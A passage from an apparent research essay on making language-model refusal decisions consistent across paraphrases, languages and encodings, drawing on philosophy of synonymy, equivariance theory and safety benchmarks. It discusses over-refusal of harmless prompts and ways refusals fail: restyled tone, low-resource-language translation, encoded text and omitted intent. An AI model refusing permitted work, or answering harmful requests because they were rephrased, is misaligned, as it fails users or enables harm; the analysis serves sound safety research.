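Raising the threshold only makes the chain longer. A threshold of 0.95 allows a step of 18 degrees, so five steps are enough to reach a vector at right angles to the first. The relation could still be transitive for a collection of texts that happened to form tight, widely separated clusters. But it is usually easy to write something in between, as this chain shows:

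- How long should I boil an egg?
- How long should I cook an egg?
- How should I cook an egg?
- What should I cook?

In a chain of rephrasings, each question resembles the next, but an answer to the first is little use to someone who asked the last. Merging each chain into a single class would make the relation transitive, but it could put very different requests in the same class, and an invariant model would have to make the same decision on all of them.

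Requiring every text in a class to resemble every other text in it doesn't work either, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) shows. Call two colored bars similar if they share a color. A green and black bar, a black and red bar, and a green and red bar are all similar to one another, but no color appears in all three. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this "the difficulty of imperfect community". Three requests could likewise resemble each other in pairs, for different reasons, even though there is nothing that all three ask for. The classes can also overlap. An all-black bar belongs with the two bars that contain black, and an all-red bar with the two that contain red, so the black and red bar is in both classes.

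### The group that would exist

These arguments do not rule out a group that describes sameness of meaning. If sameness of meaning were a true equivalence relation, its classes would be exactly the orbits of some group.

Suppose sentences a, b and c mean one thing and sentences d and e mean another. Take every permutation of the five that replaces each sentence with itself or one that means the same. There are 3! = 6 ways to rearrange the first three and 2! = 2 ways to rearrange the other two, which gives 6 × 2 = 12 permutations. They form a group, because doing one after another or undoing one always gives one of the 12, and so does leaving everything in place. The group's orbits are {a, b, c} and {d, e}. The same construction works for any equivalence relation.

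To define the group, we have to know which sentences mean the same thing, because a permutation belongs only if it replaces every sentence with one of the same meaning. If we knew that for every pair of sentences, we could assign one decision directly to each class of sentences with the same meaning and would not need a group.

Useful symmetry groups have short descriptions that don't depend on knowing which sentences mean the same. Nine swaps of neighboring positions, combined and repeated as needed, produce every ordering of ten items, and we can apply those swaps to a list without knowing what is on it. One number describes each letter shift. *Generalized grammar rules and structure-based generalization beyond classical equivariance for lexical tasks* (Petrache and Trivedi, 2024) similarly emphasizes that a symmetry lets us describe a large set of transformations briefly and formally.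 The permutation group for meanings has no known description shorter than a list of which sentences mean the same.

Even a precise definition of sameness may not provide a way to test for it. Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every input. This is an equivalence relation, so the corresponding group exists, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Pei's team avoids this difficulty by using a smaller group that leaves many equivalent programs in separate orbits.

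### Philosophical doubts about synonymy

Philosophers have long disputed whether sameness of meaning is an equivalence relation. Quine argued that we have no clear account of when two expressions are synonymous. A dictionary can't settle the matter, because lexicographers define "bachelor" as "unmarried man" on the evidence that people already use the two the same way. Quine made an exception for new notation introduced purely as an abbreviation, which is synonymous with the original expression because its creator defined it that way. Encodings fit this exception well, since a code table stipulates what each number stands for, but paraphrases depend on usage, so Quine's doubts apply to them.

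He then considered whether two expressions are synonymous if exchanging them never turns a true statement into a false one. He set aside differences in association and poetic quality, since no two expressions match in those, and looked for what he called cognitive synonymy. On one account, "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are cognitively synonymous if "All and only bachelors are unmarried men" is analytic, or true because of its meaning alone. But his account of analytic statements had already relied on synonymy, so the explanation is circular.

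Goodman went further in *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes and explains. He wanted to define meaning by what a term applies to. "Unicorn" and "centaur" both apply to nothing, yet they differ in meaning. Goodman therefore also compared longer expressions that contain them, such as "picture of a unicorn" and "picture of a centaur", which apply to different pictures. On his account, two terms have the same meaning only if they apply to the same things and each pair of matching compounds does too.

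This test separates every pair of terms. The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a description of a bachelor, though an impossible one, but not a description of an unmarried man. Anyone can construct a similar phrase for any two terms, so Goodman concluded that no two expressions have exactly the same meaning, only more or less similar meanings, depending on how interesting the differences are.

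On Goodman's view, no two expressions have exactly the same meaning. If equivalence requires exactly the same meaning, every sentence is therefore in a class of its own. The group of transformations that keep every sentence in its class then contains only the identity, and invariance under that group guarantees nothing. If being "sufficiently alike" is enough, a developer has to choose a threshold, and the relation is no longer transitive.

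Goodman's phrase is contrived, and few people would let it convince them that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are not synonyms. *In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) defends the analytic-synthetic distinction against Quine by pointing out that people who use the two terms largely agree on how to apply them. Katz argued that a theory must explain the facts that intuition recognizes, including synonymy, to count as a theory of meaning. Goodman had already answered this kind of argument in a 1947 letter, saying that even before trying to define "analytic", he could not tell whether a given sentence was analytic.

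Grice, Strawson and Katz are surely right that people recognize clear cases. Nearly everyone would agree that "How long should I boil an egg?" and "What is the right boiling time for an egg?" ask the same thing, and that agreement is enough for writing test prompts or training examples. A group also requires a judgment on every pair of texts, and those judgments must be transitive. People could agree that each neighboring pair in the chain of cooking questions asks the same thing and still deny that the first and last questions do.

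Quine ran into a similar problem in his later work on translation. According to the encyclopedia article *Quine, Willard Van Orman*, he imagined translating the language of an isolated people, starting with sentences closely tied to what a speaker can observe, such as "It is raining". A sentence's stimulus meaning for a speaker depends on which situations would prompt that speaker to agree with it. Two sentences are synonymous for a speaker if they have the same stimulus meaning for that speaker, and synonymous for a community if this holds for nearly every speaker in it.

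Sameness of meaning is an equivalence relation for a single speaker, but not for a community if it only requires that nearly every speaker agree. Suppose "nearly every speaker" means at least 95 out of 100. Sentences A and B match for everyone except speakers 1 to 5, and B and C match for everyone except speakers 6 to 10. Then A and C match for only 90 speakers, because each of the other ten matches B with one of them but not the other. The relation is therefore not transitive. The same can happen when annotators vote on whether two requests mean the same thing.

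### Symmetries beyond groups

Some researchers have responded by looking for a broader kind of symmetry that suits language better. Much of this work uses SCAN, an artificial task in which a network turns simple commands into sequences of actions. Swapping "walk" for "run" in a command should swap the corresponding actions, which is an exact equivariance.

Even in this tiny language, a group may cover only part of what a network has to learn. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, considered commands such as "walk after run". Each position can hold any of four verbs, so there are 16 such commands. The paper's symmetry group divided them into four orbits of four. The architecture guaranteed that the network treated commands within an orbit alike, but before training the network treated the four orbits differently. During training, it learned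 to give all 16 commands the same likelihood.

Petrache and Trivedi argue that group equivariance is not enough for language, and use the words "and" and "after" to show why. The command "run left and walk" becomes the actions turn left, run, walk. Changing "and" to "after" gives walk, turn left, run. This one-word swap reorders the actions, so no rule that replaces individual actions can reproduce the change.

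They propose generalized grammar rules, which specify how to build the output for a long text from the outputs for its parts. If T(x) is the sequence of actions for x, the two rules are:

T(x1 and x2) = T(x1) T(x2)

T(x1 after x2) = T(x2) T(x1)

These rules have no inverses and don't need any to cover an unlimited number of commands, because x1 and x2 can be any commands. Petrache and Trivedi also point out that the definition of equivariance uses only the rule for combining transformations, not the other group axioms.

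For natural language, however, they acknowledge that the rules are mostly unknown and may have many exceptions. They therefore propose measuring how far a system departs from a rule. For every way of filling in the rule, they count the edits needed to turn the system's output into the output that the rule predicts. If a system gives turn left, run, walk for "run left after walk", the count is 2, because we have to remove "walk" from the end and insert it at the start. The total error is

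sum of e^(−(β + log N) × L) × (number of edits)

where L is the combined length of the texts filled in, N is the number of symbols in the input alphabet, and β is a positive number that sets how quickly longer texts lose importance. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, and the weight shrinks fast enough to compensate. Petrache and Trivedi prove that the total stays finite if the length of the output grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. In principle, a developer could then train a system to make the error small.

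A small total error is a much weaker condition than exact invariance. Long texts carry so little weight in the total that a system could break the rule on most of them and still have a small error. The paper is a position paper without experiments, and it leaves learning the rules as an open problem. It also avoids assuming one universal meaning and defines what has to stay the same separately for each task. That would suit refusals, where only the decision has to match, but someone would still have to specify which requests call for the same decision.

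*A Rose by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet* (Mahadevan, 2025) takes a more abstract approach based on category theory, which studies objects and the arrows between them. Here, an arrow represents the probability a model gives to a phrase. "Charles Darwin wrote" and "Charles Darwin is the author of" have different arrows, and the framework has no exact, reversible match between them. Mahadevan therefore borrows the idea of a weak equivalence from a branch of mathematics called homotopy theory. A weak equivalence is an arrow that we treat as reversible, even if it isn't.

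This removes the need for exact inverses but still requires transitivity. By the standard definition, one weak equivalence followed by another is also a weak equivalence. Similarity above a threshold doesn't meet that condition, as with the vectors at 0, 50 and 100 degrees. The mathematics also takes the weak equivalences as given, so we can't use it to determine whether two phrases belong together.

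## When similar requests should be answered differently

Any method for making refusals consistent requires someone to decide which differences between two requests should change the model's decision. Similar wording is a poor guide, because requests that look almost alike can call for opposite decisions.

### Meaning, intent and harm

A model should answer "How do I kill a Python process?" because the question is about stopping a computer program. Changing two words turns it into a question about killing a person. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains that stronger safety training can make a model refuse the harmless question too, because it shares words with harmful ones.

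A developer could aim for the same decision whenever two requests have the same literal meaning, show the same apparent intent, or would enable the same harm if answered. Suppose one person asks, "How much salt is too much for a soup?" and another writes, "I want to ruin my flatmate's soup. How much salt is too much?" The literal question and the useful answer are the same, but the apparent intent is different. Now suppose a novelist asks for an overview of how car thieves work, and then for detailed instructions. The intent is the same both times, but the instructions would be far more useful to a thief than the overview.

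When OpenAI shifted the focus of its training from users' intent toward harm, it also changed its policy on illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues write that the new policy considers whether a response would give "meaningful facilitation", such as step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting that makes a harmful act materially easier. A model may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but not in operational detail.

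Under this policy, the model should still refuse if a user clearly states a wish to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. If the policy covered something as minor as soup, the two salt questions would get different decisions. But intent is hard to judge. Yuan's team used a model to classify about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts as benign, malicious or dual-use (seemingly legitimate but open to misuse) from their text alone. They concede that intent can be subjective and that the classifier tended to label prompts malicious.

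Harm can depend on facts that are not in the request. Turning on an oven is harmless unless someone has left a plastic bowl in it. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested 24 cases in which a change of circumstances made an ordinary action harmful. Three safety filters that saw only the action caught none of them, while a model that also received the circumstances caught the cases they missed. The researchers designed the actions to look harmless, so the filters' failure is not very surprising, but it shows that the same text can need different decisions in different situations.

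### A floor on the error of an invariant rule

If a developer builds the wrong invariance into a model, the model will make mistakes that training cannot remove. Wang and colleagues proved a lower bound on these mistakes in their general theory of equivariance.

Let f(x) be the correct decision for a text x, p(x) the probability that a user sends it, and h a rule that makes one decision for every text in an orbit. The total dissent of an orbit O is

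k(O) = min over y of [sum of p(x) over the texts x in O with f(x) ≠ y]

and the error rate of h, the probability that h(x) ≠ f(x), satisfies

err(h) ≥ sum of k(O) over all orbits

The proof is short. The rule has to pick one decision y for the whole orbit, so it is wrong on every text in the orbit that needs a different decision. The best y gives the smallest total probability of error, and that minimum is k(O). Each text belongs to only one orbit, so the rule's total error is the sum of its errors on each orbit.

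Suppose a set contains ten equally likely wordings, of which eight are harmful and two are harmless. Refusing all ten gives two errors and answering all ten gives eight, so any invariant rule is wrong on at least 20% of the set. If 5% of all requests fall in sets like this and the other sets are not mixed, any invariant rule is wrong on at least 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% of all requests.

Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) had already proved a simpler version for finite groups in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*. In that version, accuracy is at most the sum of c_p × p, where p is the share of an orbit that has its most common correct label and c_p is the share of inputs in orbits with that value of p. In the example, the bound is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 99%, the same result.

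The later paper tested the bound on pictures of digits, using a network whose output stays the same when a picture is turned or flipped. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so such a network must give both the same label and get half of them wrong. The two digits make up a fifth of the total, so the bound implies an error rate of at least 10%. On printed digits the network's error rate was 7.5%, compared with 3.4% for an ordinary network. The rate was probably below 10% because in some fonts an upside-down 9 does not look exactly like a 6, so the network could tell some of them apart.

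*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It restates the bound's assumptions that each input has one correct label and that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Neither assumption quite fits refusals. The same sentence can come from a curious student or from someone planning a theft, so even a rule with no invariance built in will make errors. People also change their wording after a refusal, which changes the distribution of inputs.

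The probabilities can matter more than the number of wordings. If the two harmless wordings in the example made up half of the requests in the set, the floor would rise from 20% to 50%. The bound also counts every error equally. In a set with eight harmless wordings and two harmful ones, the rule with the fewest errors answers all ten. A developer who can't accept the two harmful answers has to refuse all ten and be wrong 80% of the time.

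The proof uses the group only to divide the inputs into separate sets, so the same bound holds for any other way of sorting texts into classes, such as clusters of paraphrases, if the rule makes one decision per class. The bound is lower for a model that is only roughly consistent. If the model departs from its usual decision on 5% of the requests, it can correct at most that many errors, so a minimum error rate of 20% falls to 15%.

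When two sets overlap, their combined floor can be much higher than the floor of either set alone. Suppose set A contains nine harmful texts and one harmless one, and set B contains that harmless text and nine others. If all the texts are equally likely, A has a floor of 10% and B a floor of zero. A rule that gives every text in a set the same decision must decide A and B the same way, because they share a text. The combined set has nine harmful texts and ten harmless ones, so its floor is 9/19, or 47%. A chain of similar requests, like the one from boiling an egg to cooking in general, can create large mixed sets this way.

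### Minimal pairs and excessive invariance

Networks can also become too invariant through ordinary training. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) showed that the content of almost any picture can be changed without changing an image network's activations. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) found that training a network to ignore small meaningless changes made it worse at detecting small meaningful ones. Some changes altered what people saw in a picture but lay within the range where a mathematical proof guaranteed the same output, so the guaranteed output was wrong.

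The same tradeoff exists in text. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then to ignore swaps between synonyms. This cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%. But the model also became more likely to keep its answer when a word was replaced with its antonym, which should have changed the answer. The success rate of these antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. A second method drew the activations for synonyms together and pushed those for antonyms apart. It lowered the success rate of antonym attacks to about 35%, but that of synonym attacks only to about 26%.

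A test of refusals therefore needs both paraphrases and minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ as little as possible but need different decisions. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) describes the argument that such pairs mark the correct boundary between decisions. For refusals, *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) provides 340 harmless prompts with alarming words and 240 harmful prompts for comparison, although it groups them by type instead of matching them one to one.

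*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), which studies combinations of pictures and text, measures the share of minimal pairs in which the model's decision changes and the share in which both decisions are right. If the decision changes in 80 pairs out of 100 but both decisions are right in only 70, both are wrong in the other ten. A model that refuses everything would score zero on both measures.

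Developers also train models on such pairs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. For each kind of harm, its training data includes harmful prompts paired with harmless ones that keep the topic and alarming vocabulary but change the intent. The paper presents intent as the only difference the model can learn from. That seems too strong, because the harmless prompts also take the viewpoint of a defender or scholar and refer to real laws or cases. A model could learn to label scholarly language as safe without learning anything about intent.

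### A request with its stated purpose removed

Anthropic's restyled test made the purpose of harmful requests less explicit, so it is debatable whether they were still the same requests. If a tester deletes "I want to ruin my flatmate's soup" from a request, the model receives only a question that any cook might ask.

A rule based on apparent intent would refuse the original and answer the shortened version. A rule based on harm might seem to treat them alike, since the answer is the same. But a stated purpose is also evidence about what the person will do with the answer. Suppose an answer has a benefit of 1 if the person uses it well and does harm D if the person misuses it, and let q be the probability of misuse. Answering is worthwhile if

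(1 − q) × 1 > q × D

If q is 90% for people who state a bad purpose, the model should answer them only when D is below 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. If q is 1% for everyone else, it should answer them whenever D is below 0.99/0.01 = 99. The two versions should therefore get the same decision when the possible harm is trivial or extreme, and different decisions in between.

These figures are invented, and they would change, because some people will learn to leave out a bad purpose to avoid a refusal. If that raises q for the shortened version from 1% to 5%, the limit on D falls from 99 to 19, and a model would have to refuse more requests from people who mean no harm.

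It is less clear whether a change of tone should change the answer. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) found that models gave harmful answers more often after a change of tone that was meant to preserve the intent. If the intent stayed the same, the models should have refused both versions. But a frightened or curious tone can change what a reasonable reader would infer about the speaker.

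Testers could partly settle such cases by having people judge each restyled request without seeing the original, rather than copying the original's label, which may be wrong. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had a model rate the 315 requests in MultiJail, a widely used collection of harmful prompts. The model rated 45 of them benign or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

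Judges also need to know whose rules to apply. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, one requesting a factual explanation and the other advocacy. It counts the advocacy as harmful, which might suit a public broadcaster but not a campaign office. Training on such pairs sharply reduced over-refusal of requests for explanation, while refusals of the prompts it counted as harmful stayed high. A developer can therefore teach a model this boundary, but the same method would teach a misplaced boundary just as well.

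Companies are uneasy about choosing the boundary alone. OpenAI has written that if its models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A refusal policy still involves some of these moral judgments. Anthropic tried to share the choice by having about 1,000 American adults vote on rules for a chatbot or propose their own, which led to its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Such a process could help settle what the American public wants, but it has little authority over what a model should say in Korea.

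### A request adapted to local culture

Translators can translate a request word for word or adapt it to the local culture. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, instructed its translators to aim for cultural equivalence while preserving the intent, tone and harm of the English original.

Translating a prompt literally and adapting it to a local setting can produce quite different requests. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *jeonse*, a Korean system in which a tenant pays a large lump-sum deposit. Translating an English prompt about rental fraud would not produce a prompt about *jeonse*. The literal and local versions have different meanings but the same intent and kind of harm. A model should refuse to help with either fraud, and should tell a tenant how to avoid both.

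Other adaptations change what a model should say but not whether it should help. Choi's team notes that chrysanthemums are a poor thank-you gift in France because they signify death there. A model asked for help with a card to go with the flowers should agree in any country but mention the problem to a user in France. Whether to help may sometimes depend on local law, and one part of the benchmark covers laws that differ between countries, such as those on blasphemy, photography and insulting a monarch. The same issue arose in the government exercise with the copyright in *The Waste Land*.

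Local people are the obvious judges of whether an adapted request is equivalent to the original. *XL-SafetyBench* used two native speakers for each of ten countries, each with at least 15 years' residence in their country. They agreed on 93% to 98% of yes-or-no decisions about whether a prompt was valid, but only moderately on graded ratings. Two educated people also can't represent all the disagreements within a country.

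Written law is another possible standard. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, describes ML-Bench, a benchmark that covers 14 languages and bases its tests on regional regulations. Such rules give judges something definite to apply, but a developer may not want a model to enforce every law against insulting a ruler.

Adaptation also makes languages harder to compare. *XL-SafetyBench* covers 25 types of harm common to all countries and 25 specific to each, with prompts written for each country. If a model refuses more of the prompts for Japan than for Spain, the difference may come from the prompts themselves. Translation keeps the requests matched but misses local harms. Zhang's team knows of no multilingual safety test that people wrote natively in each language and that allows a clean comparison. Still, changing the language may affect a model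 more than choosing a local version over a literal one. Oppong and colleagues found that the two versions produced similar activations, which were only weakly related to those for English.

### How much of the gap could be proper

Laws and customs differ between countries, so the right answer to a request can depend on where the user is. Photographing a government building, for example, may be legal in one country and a crime in another. Some people argue that a model should therefore not always make the same decision in every language, but language is only a rough guide to location. A person in Seoul may write in English, and Spanish speakers live under the laws of many countries. A legal difference between Korea and the United States is a reason to consider the user's location, but it doesn't justify giving a person in Seoul one answer in Korean and another in English.

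Local norms also explain few of the gaps that testers have measured. Llama 3.1 8B stopped refusing 93 requests when they were put in Somali, and local norms would justify this only if all 93 were acceptable in that language. Local norms also cannot explain why Llama 3.3 70B refused to translate Swiss court rulings into French much more often than into German, since the court and the work were the same.

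Zhang's team offers more systematic evidence. They ran 61 model configurations ten times on each MultiJail prompt in ten languages, about 1.9 million responses in all, and fitted this formula:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is the model's general safety, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in a particular language. The request's difficulty has three parts: β for the prompt in English, γ for the language as a whole, and τ for anything unusual about that prompt in that language. The factor α controls how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. If α = 1, θ = 2 and the other terms are 0, the chance of a safe response is σ(2) = 88%. Raising τ to 1 lowers that chance to σ(1) = 73%.

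The highest τ values clustered in theft, property crime and weapons, while discrimination had lower ones. If legal differences caused the gaps, τ should be high for subjects on which laws disagree. Weapons laws do vary, but theft is a crime almost everywhere. The direction of the gap also depended on the model. All 16 Grok configurations failed most often in English, whereas GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The models received the same prompts, so local customs in places such as Java can't explain these opposite results.

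Translation quality had a correlation of about −0.10 with τ, so it explained only about 1% of the variation, although a few bad translations had a large effect. One turned a request about hot-wiring a car into a request about warming a car. Native speakers also examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to the FBI. This sample was small and unrepresentative, and a mismatch does not make a different decision right, since a harmful request that mentions the FBI is still harmful in Thai.

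*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) similarly argues that translation quality is unlikely to explain the differences in over-refusal that it found between six languages. Its translation scores differed by only about 0.06 between the best and worst languages, much less than over-refusal did. The two scales are not directly comparable, so this is weaker evidence than Zhang's correlation. Translating the responses back into English before grading them barely changed the average result, which makes a grading error less likely.

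Justified differences between answers may be more common in everyday use than in these tests, because most of the tests translate English prompts about acts that are harmful anywhere. If a request arrives equally often in seven languages and needs a different decision in one of them, the error bound implies that a rule that ignores language is wrong at least 1/7 of the time, or 14%. If 1% of all requests are like this, the rule is wrong on at least 0.14% of all requests. That is much smaller than the gap in Somali, but larger than Claude Opus 5's over-refusal rate of 0.09%. If the right decision depends only on the user's country, a developer could avoid this error by telling the model the country and requiring the same decision in every language within each country.

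## Building the invariance into the architecture

After choosing which requests should get the same decision, developers can try to build that consistency into the system instead of leaving it to training. They can share weights between interchangeable words, average over a group of transformations, convert every request to a standard form, decide from a language-neutral representation, or judge the response instead of the request. How much each design guarantees depends mostly on whether the wordings are exactly equivalent.

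### Sharing weights between interchangeable words

In the SCAN task, a model turns commands into actions, and swapping any of the verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" should swap only the matching actions.

The network in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* guarantees this with two parts. An aligner finds which input word each action comes from, and a translator turns that word into an action. The aligner receives only the class of each word, so it can't treat "walk" and "jump" differently. For example, it receives "walk left after run" as "verb, direction, after, verb".

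The translator does receive the word, but its weights are tied together. Picture the four verbs in a circle and the four actions in a matching circle. The score for turning a verb into an action can depend only on how many steps apart the two are, so there are four scores to learn instead of 4 × 4 = 16. Training on the command "walk" raises the score for zero steps, and the same score applies to "jump". The whole network computes

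p(y | x) = product over actions ym of [sum over positions a of p(ym | xa) × p(a | word classes)]

where xa is the input word at position a. If we move every verb and its action the same number of steps around the circle, none of the factors change, whatever the weights are.

One SCAN test shows how much this helps. The training data contain "jump" only as a command on its own, but the test uses it in longer commands such as "jump twice". *Equi-Tuning* (Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2022) found that an ordinary recurrent network got none of these commands right. White and Cotterell's network got all of them right. On another test, whose outputs were longer than any in training, it got only 28.5% right, since exchanging verbs doesn't make a command longer.

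A developer could use the same design to make a refusal independent of which first name appears in a request. Extending it to nouns in general is much harder. "Process" and "person" are both nouns, but a model should answer a question about killing a process and not one about killing a person. White and Cotterell call the need to specify the group in advance a key limitation that makes such networks hard to apply to real tasks.

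### Averaging over a group

Most developers start from a pretrained model without any such structure. They can still make any network f invariant by averaging its output over a group G with |G| elements:

F(x) = (1/|G|) × [sum of f(gx) over every g in G]

This works because replacing x with hx, where h is also in G, only reorders the sum. The terms become f(ghx), and as g runs through the group, gh also runs through every element exactly once. Basu and colleagues show that no other function with the required symmetry is closer to the original network's outputs, measured by squared differences over the group. They used a version for equivariance, which undoes each transformation on the output before averaging. With a group that swaps "jump" and "run", and some further training, this version raised the recurrent network's score on the "jump" test from 0% to 97.9%.

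Basu and colleagues also applied averaging to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a group that swaps pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she". The averaged model gives "dad" the same probability after "he is a" as it gives "mom" after "she is a", and it predicts ordinary text almost as well as before. To define the group, someone has to sort the entire vocabulary into words to swap and words to leave alone. They concede that this may be hard, so they offer a relaxed version with a third category for doubtful words. That version guarantees nothing about whole sentences, because they may contain doubtful words.

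Letter shifts avoid the sorting problem, since they form an exact group of 26 elements, but averaging over them has a different drawback. Let f score how harmful a text looks, from 0 to 1. Suppose it gives a harmful request 0.90 in its readable form, a harmless request 0.05, and any unreadable version of either 0.02. The averages are

harmful: (0.90 + 25 × 0.02) / 26 = 0.054

harmless: (0.05 + 25 × 0.02) / 26 = 0.021

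The gap between the two kinds of request has shrunk from 0.85 to 0.033. If the scores for unreadable texts also vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average varies by 0.1 × √25 / 26 = 0.019, and the two kinds become hard to tell apart. The score is the same for every shift, but 25 of the 26 texts it averages are gibberish. Computing it takes 26 runs of the network per request.

Averaging is harder for larger groups. The letters of the alphabet have 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, possible substitutions. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning*, note that exact averaging becomes intractable for large groups, and that averaging over a random sample gives up exact symmetry. This loss can be severe. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, represented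 pictures of handwritten digits as sets of 100 points in random order and trained an ordinary network to recognize the digits. It got 25.5% right. Averaging over 25 random orderings gave 22.6%, which is unsurprising because 100 points have about 10^158 orderings.

Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, covered every substitution at once with less computation. They replaced the learned vector that a language model normally has for each token with a random one, redrawn for each text, so a letter kept the same vector throughout one text but had a different one in the next. Averaged over these draws, the model's probabilities for "egg" and "add" must be equal, since both consist of one letter followed by another letter twice.

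In a long text, such a model can infer each symbol's role. After 511 characters, its perplexity was 3.38, against 2.00 for an ordinary model. By then, a small network that read its activations could identify the letters behind a substitution cipher with 99.6% precision. But early in a text, the gap in perplexity was about nine times the ordinary model's perplexity. "How long should I boil an egg?" has only 30 characters, so a refusal rule built this way could use little besides the pattern of repeated letters. Huang and colleagues themselves call the property "far too strong" for most practical applications. The property also guarantees only that two versions of a request have the same chance of a refusal. Each run draws new vectors, so the decisions could still differ.

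### Canonical forms

A canonical form avoids the averaging. A function c turns every equivalent input into the same standard representative, and the network then runs once:

F(x) = f(c(x)), where c(gx) = c(x)

For lists, c can sort the items. For letter shifts, c can generate all 26 versions of a text and keep the one to which a language model assigns the highest probability, breaking ties by a fixed rule. Since "egg" and "fhh" have the same 26 versions, c picks the same one for both. The harm score is then 0.90 for the harmful request and 0.05 for the harmless one, with no dilution.

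The invariance is exact even if the language model that ranks the versions is poor. "Cold" and "frog" are shifts of each other, so c has to turn one of them into the other. The result will be wrong for some writers, but c will make the same error every time. A system can therefore use a learned component and still have an exact guarantee, provided that an exact rule supplies the same list of candidates for every equivalent text.

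Ma and colleagues show that averaging and canonical forms are two ends of one scale. A system can average over every version of an input, average over a few chosen versions, or use just one. They also prove that f(c(x)) can represent every invariant function if and only if c merges only equivalent inputs. If c merges inputs that are not equivalent, some correct decisions become impossible, however good f is.

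**Undoing encodings.** Software can convert character codes back into letters without error, so a request leads to the same decision whether it is written in letters or codes. This works only for encodings that someone has listed, and the software also has to recognize when one applies. The numbers 101, 103 and 103 spell "egg" in ASCII, but someone who types them might be adding up prices. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can also read encoded requests that no filter with much less computing power can detect.

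A system can translate every request into English and decide how to respond based on the translation. This guarantees consistency only if the German and Somali versions of a question produce exactly the same English sentence, which they generally won't. One might become "How long should I boil an egg?" and the other "How long do I need to cook an egg?" Translation therefore turns the cross-language problem into a paraphrase problem within English. That could still help a lot, because models have had most of their safety training in English.

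The value of basing a safety decision on a translated request depends on the translator. Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, compared systems that translate into English, scoring their output from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. Llama 3.3 70B scored 51.0 on about 200 languages, but only 26.2 on Bible verses from 1,560 languages. Their own system scored 55.4 and 41.3. Some of the drop may come from the change of text, but translations of that quality would often misstate the request. Such an error can make a harmful request look innocent, as when a MultiJail translation turned hot-wiring a car into warming one.

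A model could also restate each request in a plain, standard style before another model decides how to respond, which would remove differences in tone and formality. Rewriting a request that is already in standard form should leave it unchanged, so the rewriting function c should satisfy c(c(x)) = c(x). When models repeatedly paraphrased their own output, they tended to end up alternating between two versions instead. The rewriting model also has to decide what counts as style. If it drops "I want to ruin my flatmate's soup" as background, the request becomes identical to one without that stated intent, though the two may need different decisions.

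### The continuity theorem

Another defect of some canonical forms is that a tiny change in the input can cause a large change in the output. A function without such jumps is called continuous, and sorting single numbers is an example. If one number rises from 2.9 to 3.1 while another stays at 3.0, the sorted list moves smoothly from (2.9, 3.0) to (3.0, 3.1).

Sorting points in a plane by their first coordinate is not continuous, so a small change in the points can cause a large change in the sorted list. The points (0, 5) and (0.01, −5) are already in order. If the first point moves to (0.02, 5), the order reverses, and the first entry in the list changes from (0, 5) to (0.01, −5). The network now receives a very different list, although only one point moved, by 0.02.

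Dym and colleagues proved that such jumps are unavoidable for several common groups. No continuous canonical form exists for reordering two or more points with two or more coordinates each, for rotating n points in d dimensions when n ≥ d ≥ 2, or for rotating and reflecting them when n > d.

Their proofs use topology, but their simplest example has a short elementary proof. Treat two numbers as equivalent if they differ by a whole number, such as 0.3 and 2.3. A canonical form must then be c(x) = x − m(x), where m(x) is a whole number. If c is continuous, so is m, and a continuous function that takes only whole-number values must be constant. But c(x + 1) = c(x) requires m(x + 1) = m(x) + 1, so m can't be constant and c can't be continuous.

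In the experiment with handwritten digits, sorting the points by their first coordinate raised accuracy from 25.5% to 85.6%, so invariance added about sixty percentage points despite the jumps. A weighted average over orderings, which removes the jumps, added about three more and reached 88.7%. The researchers sorted the points along randomly chosen directions and weighted each ordering by the share of directions that produced it. Those shares change gradually as the points move, which keeps the average continuous.

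Lin and Levie (2025), in *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks*, restore continuity in another way. They let the canonical form depend on the network as well as the input, choosing whichever version gives the network's highest score:

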